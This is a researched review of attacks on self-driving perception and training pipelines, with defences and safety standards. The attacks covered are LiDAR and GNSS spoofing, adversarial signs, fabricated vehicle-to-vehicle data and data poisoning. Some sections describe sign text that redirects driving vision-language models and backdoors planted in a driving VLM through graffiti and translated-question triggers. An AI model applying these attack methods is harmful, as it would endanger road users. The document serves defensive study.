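A LiDAR sends out a laser pulse and measures the time until the reflection returns. The distance to the reflecting surface is

d = cΔt / 2

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the measured time. The division by two accounts for the journey out and back, so a reflection after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this in thousands of directions to build a point cloud, and detection software looks for groups of points shaped like cars or people.

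A basic LiDAR can't distinguish its own reflected pulses from another laser's. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the sensor records a surface at 15 metres, and many well-timed pulses can form the outline of a car. To hide a real object, the attacker fires rapid pulses while the sensor scans it, which keeps the sensor from recording the true reflections. Some newer LiDARs vary their timing at random or give their pulses a signature, which makes false points much harder to inject. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that phantom objects within five metres remain difficult to create against modern equipment, because a nearby object needs many precisely placed points.

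In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of attack on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. They took the LiDAR points of real vehicles and inserted them into other scenes as phantoms, typically 15 to 20 metres ahead, after calculating which points each phantom would hide. In the removal tests, they deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around a real vehicle. They ran nine detectors on the altered recordings. The table gives five detectors' results for the densest stationary phantoms and the widest removal sector.

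| Detector | Accuracy score without attack | Phantoms detected as real | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (one scan) | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (one scan and camera images) | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| DSVT (one scan) | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF-8f (eight scans) | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT (32 scans) | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The detectors that were more accurate on normal data were generally less affected by missing points but registered more phantoms as real objects. Discarding low-confidence detections would not have solved the problem, since most detectors gave at least a fifth of the phantoms a confidence above 0.7. The success rate was only 7% to 14% for the sparsest phantoms, which moved along with the car.

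Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method leads detectors to accept inserted objects as normal. To give a detector more examples, engineers copy vehicles from one recording and paste them into another, often without correcting the parts of the scene that the pasted vehicles should hide. To test their explanation, the researchers gave one detector a memory of which spaces had been occupied. It missed slightly fewer real vehicles but accepted more phantoms in five of the six injection settings. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they changed the detector's memory and not its training method. The removal figures may also include some vehicles that the detectors would have missed without an attack.

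### Phantom obstacles from mirrors

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) fooled a LiDAR with about $60 worth of mirrors. If a pulse hits a mirror five metres from the car, bounces to a wall seven metres from the mirror and returns the same way, the sensor records a surface 12 metres away, behind the mirror, because it calculates position as if light had travelled in a straight line. At a different angle, the mirror can deflect pulses away from a real obstacle and towards the ground, so the scan shows clear road. Pulse signatures should not help against this attack, because the reflected light comes from the car's own LiDAR.

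The researchers tested the mirrors on a Kia Soul EV that carried a research LiDAR and ran the open-source Autoware instead of Kia's own driver assistance. Autoware drove the car at 8 km/h in a car park, and the car stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. The detector labelled the phantom a vehicle with up to 74% confidence. At one mirror angle, the phantom appeared so late that the car braked abruptly mid-turn.

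They also hid from the LiDAR a half-metre traffic cone four metres in front of the stationary car. This test covered only perception, so it doesn't show whether Autoware would have driven into the cone.

The only collisions happened in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. This happened with all three mirror arrangements the researchers listed. The following car kept its distance using a simple rule, so the result is weak evidence of how often an attentive driver, or a car with automatic emergency braking, would crash.

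### Misleading the car about its own position

Many self-driving systems also use LiDAR to work out the car's position. In scan matching, the software lines up each new scan with earlier scans or a stored map, and calculates the car's movement from the shift between them. An error of 0.29 metres on a local road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, is enough to put a car on the lane line, according to *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025).

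Researchers aimed a roadside laser at a small outdoor ground robot that relied on LiDAR alone for its position. The laser caused position errors of 2.8 to 8.4 metres, depending on the type of attack and which of three positioning programs the robot used. The attacker had to choose a place where the features that mattered for scan matching lay mostly in one direction. With buildings on all sides, the software could use the parts of the scan that the laser didn't reach.

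Injecting points generally did more damage than removing them in simulation, but removing them worked better in the outdoor tests on the robot, probably because the laser could fill only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 rows. The phantom results in *ATLAS* come entirely from simulation, so they might also be weaker with real equipment.

The group's next attack, described in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), worked in places with plenty of landmarks. It injected a false wall or corner, shaped so that its points all pulled the match in the same direction. It also moved the false surface between scans, but not so far that the software stopped treating it as the same surface. Because the software assumes the wall is fixed, when the wall comes closer it calculates that the car has moved towards it. The errors build up from scan to scan.

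In simulated attacks on recordings from a university campus, the older method with a stationary wall caused an error of at least three metres in 22.8% of trials, and the new method did so in 87.2%. An indoor test with a real laser, aimed at a robot-like rig carrying a LiDAR and a motion sensor, had a success rate close to 100%. That rate comes from running the positioning software many times on the recorded data with different random settings, so it reflects how consistently the software failed on those recordings, not how many separate laser attacks succeeded. The attacker has to know the LiDAR's scan pattern, so random timing in newer models may defeat the method.

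An attacker can disrupt a car's lidar positioning without a laser. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid roadside landmarks under material that absorbs infrared light. Removing the most important landmarks from the KITTI driving dataset made three matching models much less accurate, and hiding a few caused noticeable drift in Autoware. A physical trial with covered objects reproduced the dataset results. To choose which landmarks to hide, however, the attacker needs a copy of the car's positioning model.

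A satellite positioning receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and an attacker can transmit imitations that the receiver accepts as genuine. In what Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe as a "carry-off" attack, the imitations first match the real signals and then gradually overpower them. The receiver then reports a false route with no sudden jump that would reveal the attack.

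Such attacks are usually accurate only to within metres, and self-driving systems combine satellite positions with data from motion sensors, LiDAR and cameras. Both factors limit the effect but don't remove it. The review cites Shen and colleagues, who targeted moments when the satellite position could outweigh data from the more reliable sensors. On recorded driving data, their attack shifted the combined position far enough to take a car off the road.

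### Cameras and road signs

A vehicle's vision model recognizes a stop sign by patterns in the camera image, and an attacker can search for a small change to those patterns that makes the model misclassify the sign. A change that works on one photograph usually fails when the car moves, so attackers optimize the pattern over many distances, angles and lighting conditions before printing it as a sticker or projecting it onto a surface.

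Some methods leave the sign untouched. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, causing a sign-recognition model to classify it as 80 km/h. In another, reflective patches caused recognition errors when headlights lit them at night but were inconspicuous by day. Both experiments tested recognition models, not the behaviour of a car.

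Researchers have also tested sign recognition in commercial cars. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), printed speed-limit signs with subtle changes consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks worked reliably against a particular function of one system, but most worked poorly on others. One reason is that commercial systems often store a sign after it leaves the camera's view. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore prevent the system from recognizing it throughout the approach, because a single correct reading is enough for the system to store it.

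A misread speed limit sign does not always change how the car drives. If the software also has the limit from a map, it can ignore an implausible reading. If the system only displays the limit, the driver still chooses the speed.

### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and can propose a driving plan. The model can read the words on a sign or an advertisement. If it treats them as an instruction, an attacker may need only legible text rather than a specially optimized pattern.

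*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited photographs of real streets. The model received six camera views and a user's instruction, then chose from a fixed set of driving actions. In one scene, an advertisement led it to plan a right turn. With an added safeguard that judged whether the text was relevant, it planned to continue straight. *CHAI* (2025) used deceptive signs against driving and drone models, and against a small robotic vehicle. Neither paper tested a production car.

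The weakness resembles that of an in-car assistant that follows an instruction in a stranger's message. But an assistant can treat message text as something to summarize, whereas a driving model has to obey some of the text it sees. In another test from the 2026 paper, the unprotected model was told to drive forward and did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. A rule to ignore all written instructions would make that error more common. A safeguard that judges relevance can distinguish an advertisement from a road sign, but a convincing forged "Road Closed" sign would probably deceive it, as it would many human drivers.

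### False reports from other vehicles

Cars can also share what their sensors detect, which is called collaborative perception. For example, a car whose view is blocked by a lorry can receive data from another car that can see past it. This could prevent accidents, but the receiving car then acts on measurements it can't make itself. A digital signature proves which vehicle sent the data but doesn't prove that the data is true, so an attacker can use a properly registered car to send false reports.

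*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that alter the data vehicles share with each other in real time, to make other cars brake hard or to raise the risk of a collision. The attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time in a detailed simulation, and real-world experiments showed that they are feasible. As a defence, benign vehicles compare their observations to detect fabricated data. In simulation, this detected 91.5% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

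That false alarm rate would be a serious problem on the road. If one check in 1,000 involved a real attack, the defence would raise about 30 false alarms for each attack it caught. The defence also works only when an honest vehicle can see the disputed spot, but shared data is most useful for places that few other vehicles can see.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents a subtler attack that changes the position of objects in the shared data while evading anomaly checks. The attacker's software observes the situation, predicts what will happen and plans a sequence of false reports that leads to unsafe driving. The paper also proposes a defence that examines individual objects to better detect small local changes. Production cars don't yet routinely exchange detailed sensor data, so these attacks mainly concern research systems and future designs.

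### When a sensor error becomes a crash

A false reading causes a crash only if it changes how the car moves. In the self-driving systems that Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed, one program detects objects, and others track them from scan to scan, predict their paths and plan the car's response. Each step can correct an error or pass it on.

| Step | What can absorb the error | What lets it through |
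|---|---|---|
| Combining sensors | The camera still sees a vehicle that is missing from the LiDAR scan | The deceived sensor outweighs the others, or the attacker deceives several at once |
| Tracking | The software tolerates an object that disappears for a moment | The error lasts for many scans |
| Prediction | The software smooths the object's path or makes no prediction for a stationary object | The object appears to be moving into the car's lane |
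| Planning | The object is far away or irrelevant to the route | The object is close to the car's path, in a situation where it affects the next manoeuvre |

Prediction can also make an attack easier. To cause hard braking directly, an attacker has to create a phantom very close to the car, where false LiDAR points are hardest to place. A moving phantom at medium range may be enough if the car's software tracks it and predicts that it will cut in. But the attacker must keep the phantom moving consistently from scan to scan. In earlier research that the review cites, sustaining a prediction error over six frames in a row was much harder than causing one in a single frame.

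The attacker's goal determines how long an error must last. A phantom obstacle only has to last until the car brakes, but a real obstacle must stay hidden until the car can no longer avoid it. Each simulated attack in *ATLAS* could last up to 3.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 44 metres in that time, more than it normally needs to stop on a dry road. But the detectors recovered quickly. One that used four scans missed about 90% of the targeted vehicles when all four were false, but only about 15% after a single clean scan.

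Whether an attack on a prediction model affects a vehicle can depend on how the vehicle's software uses the model. Baidu's Apollo uses the kind of prediction model that researchers have attacked, but only when another vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes, so an attack that works on the model alone could have no effect on Apollo for most of a journey.

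Zhang, Luo and colleagues also used the nuScenes dataset of recorded drives to find new ways for small errors to grow. When they switched a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the vehicle's history and the system temporarily stopped predicting its path. A one-second delay in the LiDAR data made a detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In another case, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position led the software to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. These tests show failures in perception and prediction, but no car acted on the results.

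The review found 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, only 4 of which researchers had tested against a system that combined sensors. The success rates for the other 55 probably overstate the danger to cars with several kinds of sensor, but nobody can say by how much without repeating the tests. The account of how errors spread is largely expert judgement. Fifteen specialists checked parts of it and mostly agreed, but only 53% were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty. The account also excludes end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data into a driving plan without these separate steps, so the protections in the table may not exist in those models.

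### Cross-checking between sensors

Combining sensors merges their data into a single estimate, which false data can distort. Cross-checking keeps at least two estimates separate and looks for disagreement between them. Combining sensors alone did not prevent attacks in these experiments. LoGoNet, the detector in *ATLAS* that also used camera images, accepted phantoms about as often as comparable detectors that used only LiDAR. Two of the three positioning programs that *D-SLAMSpoof* defeated already merged motion-sensor data with the LiDAR scans.

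Nagata and colleagues then used motion data as a separate check. Wheel sensors and motion sensors estimate the car's movement without looking at its surroundings, so a false wall doesn't affect them. The defence calculates

D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂

where E₁ measures the disagreement between the two estimates about the direction of travel, E₂ measures the disagreement about speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. If D exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the LiDAR position and navigates by the motion data until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the spoofing errors. The motion estimate drifts over time, so it can bridge a short attack but not replace LiDAR for a whole journey. The researchers also found it difficult to choose good weights for an unfamiliar route.

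Cross-checking objects is harder because sensors often disagree even when there is no attack. At night, a LiDAR may detect an unlit obstacle that the camera misses. If the software rejects every object that only the LiDAR detects, it will ignore the phantom from a mirror, but the car may hit the unlit obstacle. If the software accepts objects that only one sensor detects, the phantom can stop the car.

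An attacker can also try to keep the sensors' readings consistent with each other. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that deceived several models combining camera and LiDAR data by placing false LiDAR points consistent with the camera image. Cao and colleagues, whose work the 2025 review cites, designed a physical object that both camera and LiDAR fail to detect. A third kind of sensor makes such attacks more difficult. Yahia and colleagues added a thermal camera to their test car, and it showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on the warm road and nothing unusual where the LiDAR detected a vehicle. The thermal camera would be less useful when objects and the road are at similar temperatures, or for small and distant mirrors.

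The car also has to respond when its sensors disagree. Yahia and colleagues warn that an unexplained LiDAR object may lead the software to brake hard even though the camera detects nothing. An attacker who wants to stop the car then only has to make the sensors disagree, which is easier than deceiving all of them. Yahia and colleagues suggest reducing speed until later readings resolve the conflict. Slowing gradually gives the driver behind more time to react, but it leaves the car less room to stop if the obstacle is real.

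## Poisoning the data that driving models learn from

Cross-checks between sensors can catch a false signal, but they don't show whether an attacker has poisoned the data that a model learned from. Gupta and Passerone define training data poisoning formally.

If D is the honest training set, the attacker turns it into

D′ = D ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε

where Δ is the set of examples that the attacker added, altered or mislabelled, and ε is the largest number they can get in. The manufacturer then trains on D′ as usual and chooses the model settings θ that make the total error smallest:

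θ′ = arg min Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y), summed over all examples (x, y) in D′

Here x is an input such as a camera image, y is the recorded answer, f_θ(x) is the model's answer, and ℓ measures how far apart the two answers are. Training uses the attacker's examples in the same way as any others. The attacker has to keep D′ similar enough to D to pass the manufacturer's data checks.

An availability attack makes the model worse at its whole task, while a targeted attack makes it fail on chosen cases, such as one type of vehicle. A backdoor makes the model respond in a planted way only when a chosen trigger is present, and the model otherwise behaves normally. An attacker usually needs access to more of the data for an availability attack, because the false examples have to outweigh many correct ones. A backdoor can need far fewer poisoned examples, because clean data rarely contains the trigger and so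 does little to counteract them.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label flipping, which gives an unchanged image a wrong label, from clean-label attacks, which alter the image slightly and keep its correct label. A second annotator can catch a flipped label, but checking labels would not reveal a clean-label attack because the labels are correct.

### How a backdoored model passes its test

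In this invented example, a carmaker is training a sign-recognition model on 100,000 images. An attacker adds 500 pictures of stop signs, each with a small blue square on the sign and labelled as a 60 km/h sign. These make up about 0.5% of the training set.

| Test | Model trained on D | Model trained on D′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary images | 9,800 correct (98.0%) | 9,790 correct (97.9%) |
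| 200 stop signs without a blue square | 196 correct | 195 correct |
| The same 200 signs with a blue square | 194 correct | 8 correct |

Accuracy can easily differ by 0.1 percentage points between two training runs on clean data, so the first test gives engineers no reason to reject the model. Even if ten of the ordinary test images showed a stop sign with a blue square, accuracy would fall by only about another 0.1 points. The last test exposes the backdoor, but engineers would run it only if they already suspected that a blue square was the trigger.

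An attacker who puts a deceptive sticker on a sign has to exploit a weakness that a model trained on clean data already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first chooses a pattern, and training on poisoned data then makes the model vulnerable to it.

On the road, a trigger has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports success rates above 98% for single physical triggers that make a detector misclassify an object or miss it. For LiDAR, earlier researchers used a large ball on a vehicle's roof as the trigger, and *MOBA* (2025) designs triggers around the materials that a LiDAR detects. An attacker could mount such an object on their own vehicle, and nearby cars running the poisoned model would then fail to detect that vehicle accurately.

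The detector's design affects what a trigger can do. In *Mirage* (2026), a clean-label backdoor against two LiDAR detectors, the trigger almost always disrupted detection of the real object, but turning that object into a phantom car was harder in the detector that kept more of the scene's vertical structure. The trigger in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) is a coordinated pattern of movement by several nearby vehicles rather than an object, so someone inspecting single images would see only normal traffic.

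### A rider who disappears

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts how the scene ahead will develop. They used two linked open-source models, VaViM, which makes the prediction, and VaVAM, which plans the car's path from it. The training data were 28,130 clips from the public nuScenes dataset, each with four input frames and four frames for the model to predict.

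The researchers poisoned the clips by inserting an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and leaving the other four unchanged. VaViM therefore learned that such a rider disappears and leaves the road clear. They did not alter the data used to train VaVAM to plan a path.

| Model and road user shown | Missing from all predicted frames | Planned path continues when the car should yield | Both |
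|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning, yellow-helmeted rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned, yellow-helmeted rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow-helmeted rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

On clips without the trigger, the model with 5% poisoning had a slightly lower path error than the clean model (33.8 against 37.2) and a better image quality score, so a manufacturer comparing only these figures would have preferred the poisoned model.

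The unpoisoned model also lost the rider in almost a fifth of the tests, so the poisoning accounts for most but not all of the 92.5%. The results for the blue rider and the yellow bicycle suggest that the backdoor partly spread to similar road users. That would make the backdoor more dangerous but also easier to find, because engineers might notice that the model often loses cyclists.

The experiment supports the claim that the false prediction reaches the planner better than it supports an estimate of how often a car would hit someone. Shuai and colleagues list only 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5% setting, so the percentages may come from only a few distinct scenes. They checked the planned paths against recordings and did not have a real or simulated car drive them. The models also used only a front camera, and a car with radar or LiDAR would have had another chance to detect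 the rider.

### Graffiti and a question in another language

DriveVLM is a vision-language model that answers questions about a driving scene from six camera views. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in two sizes of the model, using driving questions and answers based on nuScenes. Their trigger combined graffiti, which an image generator added to surfaces such as building walls, with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. When both appeared, the model was supposed to give the attacker's preset output. The researchers also trained versions with only the graffiti or only the translation as the trigger. The table gives success rates with 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the training data poisoned.

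| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and translated question | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |
| Translated question only | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Graffiti only | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |

The language of the question accounts for most of the attack's success. A stranger could add graffiti to a street, but graffiti alone worked poorly, especially on the larger model. To use the combined trigger, an attacker would also need someone or something in the car to ask the question in the right language. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 triggered test cases per setting, so small differences between rows mean little.

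Wang, Liang and colleagues say that the backdoor improved the model's ordinary answers, but their scores are mixed. With 10% poisoning, the smaller model's BLEU-1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 62.0 to 65.5. ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 72.0 to 70.1, as did CIDEr, from 3.20 to 3.07. All three scores compare wording, so they are poor measures of whether the model's driving advice is safe.

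### Damaged shapes and flipped labels

Two other experiments tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, which needed far more poisoned data. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish two classes of object using 3,000 three-dimensional shapes from ModelNet, a public collection of computer-designed objects. They poisoned one class by randomly deleting half the points from some of its shapes, and left the labels correct.

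At a poisoning rate of 40%, the extra missed objects amounted to 5.8% of the test set. The researchers then used the poisoned shapes to train a generator, a program that produces synthetic examples, and trained the classifier on its output, which raised the figure to 17.6%. Only 300 of the 600 test shapes belong to the class that the attacker wanted the classifier to miss, so the extra misses amount to about 106 of those 300 objects, or more than a third.

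Carmakers use synthetic examples to fill gaps in their data, and some researchers had expected this to dilute poisoned data. Here it amplified the poison, though only with one generator and one kind of damage. Designed shapes are also much cleaner than road scans, so a detector trained on sparse scans of distant cars may cope better with missing points.

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) examines federated learning, in which each vehicle trains a model on its own data and shares changes to the model instead of the data. In a simulation of 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data, vehicles exchanged these changes directly with their neighbours, without a central server. The model was trained to recognize malicious safety messages between vehicles, not to drive.

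Sharing raised the average accuracy from 68.1% to 80.0%. The researchers then flipped all the training labels in some of the vehicles.

| Vehicles with flipped labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| 25 | 73.8% |
| 47 | 66.2% |
| 70 | 53.1% |

With half of the 94 vehicles poisoned, the group did worse than if each vehicle had trained alone on clean data. With 70 poisoned, the model was little more accurate than random guessing between its two possible answers. But it would be hard for an attacker to control even 25 of the 94 vehicles, and the researchers poisoned the ones that had learned best on their own, which an attacker may not be able to identify. When they flipped a quarter of the labels in 25 vehicles, accuracy fell by only three points.

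### Who could insert the data

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research on poisoning tends to assume attackers can alter an impractically large share of the training data. A 40% poisoning rate fits that criticism. But some attacks need very little poisoned data. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, cite attacks that succeeded nearly 98% of the time after altering 0.1% of a dataset. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor that redirects a robot's whole task with a 1% poisoning rate.

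Access is therefore a bigger obstacle for attackers than the amount of data they must poison. Gupta and Passerone judge that poisoning generally requires privileged access to the data or the training process, whereas someone at the roadside can attack a sensor. *State Backdoor* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier backdoors in robot models for relying on synthetic data and assuming access to the training process.

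A labelling supplier already has part of that access. Its staff could mislabel every picture that contains some rare object, such as a particular trailer, and that object would become the trigger. If they can only return labels, they can't insert new objects into the images. The manufacturer can send a random sample to a second supplier and compare the labels, but a small sample may contain none of the affected pictures. If 500 of 100,000 pictures are mislabelled, a random sample of 100 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

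**A public dataset** may be easier to reach. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a huge collection of web images by buying expired internet addresses listed in it. Driving datasets such as nuScenes are harder to change this way because their creators record them with their own vehicles. An attacker could instead publish an altered copy under a trustworthy name. A carmaker with millions of its own recordings needs public datasets less than a university or a small supplier does.

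**A pretrained model** can carry a backdoor into a company that never handles the poisoned data. Developers often take a published model and fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, but this doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) placed one in the parts of a robot model that fine-tuning changes least, and it stayed largely intact after extensive training on clean data. The result comes from robots, but driving developers also build on published models. For a company that does, a backdoored model is probably the most practical route of attack, because the attacker needs no access to the company's systems.

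**An intruder in the pipeline** could change recordings, labels or the choice of training data directly. Kaspersky reached a carmaker's telematics servers through a contractor's public website, which makes such an intrusion plausible, although those servers did not hold training data. An intruder with enough access might prefer to replace the finished model or alter the training program, and checks on the data would detect neither. Poisoned data, however, can still affect models trained after the company has removed the intruder.

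An attacker can **stage scenes before fleet cars** without hacking into anything. BMW's scheme records data after hard braking or a sudden swerve, which someone on the road can provoke. Selection scores that favour risky and unfamiliar scenes would help the first staged clips get into the training set, but later clips would score lower as the scene became familiar. If a backdoor requires poisoning 0.1% of a million-clip training set, the attacker must get 1,000 clips selected.

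Labels are a further problem for an attacker who stages scenes. If the attacker drives past with a ball on the roof, annotators will still label the vehicle correctly, and the model may become better at recognizing such vehicles. Staging looks more promising against models that learn by imitation, because the driver's behaviour serves as the label. The owner of a participating car could repeatedly drive the wrong way past a chosen marker. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, found that simple edits to recorded demonstrations could plant a backdoor in a model that learned from them. But they edited the dataset directly and did not have to get staged behaviour past a manufacturer's selection process.

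These poisoning experiments all used research models and datasets, so they don't establish that anyone has poisoned a model in a production car. Grosse and colleagues mention reported cases of poisoning in industry but don't link them to vehicles. A real case could be hard to recognize, because a car that misses a rider after poisoning looks much like one whose model had too few good examples to learn from. Investigators would need the training data as well as the car to tell the two apart.

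### Records of where data came from

A provenance record shows where each training example came from, who labelled it and who changed it. If the record also stores a digital fingerprint of the file, the manufacturer can detect later changes. If a supplier proves dishonest, the manufacturer can use the record to find everything that supplier contributed, identify the models trained on it and retrain them without it.

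Such records don't show whether the original data was trustworthy. Esfandiari and colleagues point out that standard security procedures miss insiders and people who use stolen credentials or imitate a trusted name. A staged scene would have an accurate record, since a real customer's car would have recorded it on a real road. Likewise, a signature on a pretrained model identifies the publisher but doesn't prove that the training data wasn't poisoned.

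Tracking provenance can also conflict with privacy, which is why BMW removes the vehicle identification number from its recordings. A random code for each car would let a manufacturer limit how many clips any car contributes without storing the owner's identity with the clips. With a limit of 20 clips per car, an attacker who needs 1,000 would have to use at least 50 cars. However, the code would link all of a car's recordings, and a series of locations can identify its owner.

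### Filtering the training set

Inspection by eye is a weak defence against clean-label attacks. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned examples that had subtle changes and correct labels. Their own method, SAGE, starts with a few examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned, and compares every other example with them. The score for example i is

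ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between example i and confirmed example j, and gⱼ is 1 if j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes example i if the score is at least 0.5. In the main test, experts had confirmed 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones. If an image resembled all 22 equally, it would score 2/22, or about 0.09, so SAGE removes only images that are much closer to the poisoned pair.

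The researchers tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images of animals and vehicles. Against targeted attacks that needed no trigger, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and reduced the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. It discarded less than 2% of the training set, though between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. One competing method discarded about 40% of the data in some tests. Discarding that much of a driving model's training data could remove many of the rare scenes that the manufacturer most needs.

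SAGE did less well against backdoors. Four attacks that poisoned 1% of the images succeeded 90% to 94% of the time without a defence and 13% to 46% of the time after filtering. On Tiny ImageNet, a set with 200 kinds of object, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images in the one attack tested, but filtering still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

SAGE needs two confirmed poisoned examples, which is a serious limitation because a manufacturer that has them already knows about the attack. It may therefore be more useful for cleaning up after an attack is discovered than for discovering one. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE on driving data or against an attacker who tries to evade it, for example by making the poisoned examples less alike.

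Esfandiari and colleagues propose a test for detecting an attack by comparing new data with data collected from the same source when it was clean. They prove that successful poisoning must leave a statistical difference, and that their test can detect it more reliably than guessing. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the test's miss rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method, but its false alarm rate was 0.4 points lower. The main difficulty for a carmaker may be that fleet data also changes for harmless reasons, such as the first snow or a new camera.

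### Searching a model for triggers

Engineers can also examine the finished model, which is their only option if they downloaded it without its training data. For each label a classifier can assign, a method called Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest image change that produces that label on many different inputs. If a tiny patch makes the model classify almost any sign as a 60 km/h sign, while every other label requires a large change, the model probably has a backdoor.

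The method uses 1,000 clean examples, according to Han and colleagues. These are hard to get because the engineers must be sure that every example is clean. Han and colleagues cite research in which five defences that relied on a set presumed to be clean failed badly when less than 1% of it was poisoned.

Searching for a small patch is also better suited to the blue square than to the triggers in the driving experiments. A yellow-helmeted rider changes size and position from frame to frame, and a movement pattern or a translated question isn't a patch. Another problem is that a path planner has no short list of possible answers to check one by one.

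Engineers can test for the harmful behaviour instead of searching for the trigger. For a world model, they could insert many kinds of road user into recorded scenes and check that none vanishes from the prediction without a reason. They would not have to guess the exact helmet, since the backdoor in *BadDreamer* also affected some similar road users. They would still miss a trigger unlike anything in their tests, so the car also needs a way to brake that doesn't depend on the poisoned model. An emergency braking system with its own radar could still react to the rider, provided its software had not learned from the same recordings.

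## How security risks differ from functional safety hazards

If a driving model misses a cyclist, the cyclist is in the same danger whether someone poisoned the training data or the data contained too few cyclists. Carmakers nevertheless analyse the two causes under different standards. Defenders of this separation argue that attacks differ in kind from accidents, but there is a serious objection to each of the argument's six premises.

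### What the three standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard. Its first part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits the standard to hazards that arise when a vehicle's safety-related electronics or software malfunction. The cause can be a random hardware failure, such as a worn-out chip, or a systematic failure, such as a programming error that reappears whenever the same conditions do.

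A function can also be dangerous when it works as designed. For example, an emergency braking system may not recognize a pedestrian carrying a large box. ISO 21448 covers these cases, in which a function's specification or performance is inadequate. Liotou and colleagues consider it the most directly applicable standard for AI-based perception, because engineers can't formally verify deep learning models by conventional methods.

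ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver not watching the road because the car is steering. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The engineering website GlobalSpec quotes an example of feature abuse from a draft of the standard, in which a driver attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for real ones.

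Attacks are covered by ISO/SAE 21434, a joint standard from ISO and the engineering association SAE International. The standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions" that brings about a threat. It applies to the electronics of production vehicles from the first concept to decommissioning, but not to back-end servers. It replaced SAE's J3061 guidebook, which, according to *Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), already distinguished accidents from purposeful attacks. The guidebook counted every safety-critical system as cybersecurity-critical, but not every cybersecurity-critical system as safety-critical. A brake controller is both, while a system that stores the owner's address may be only cybersecurity-critical.

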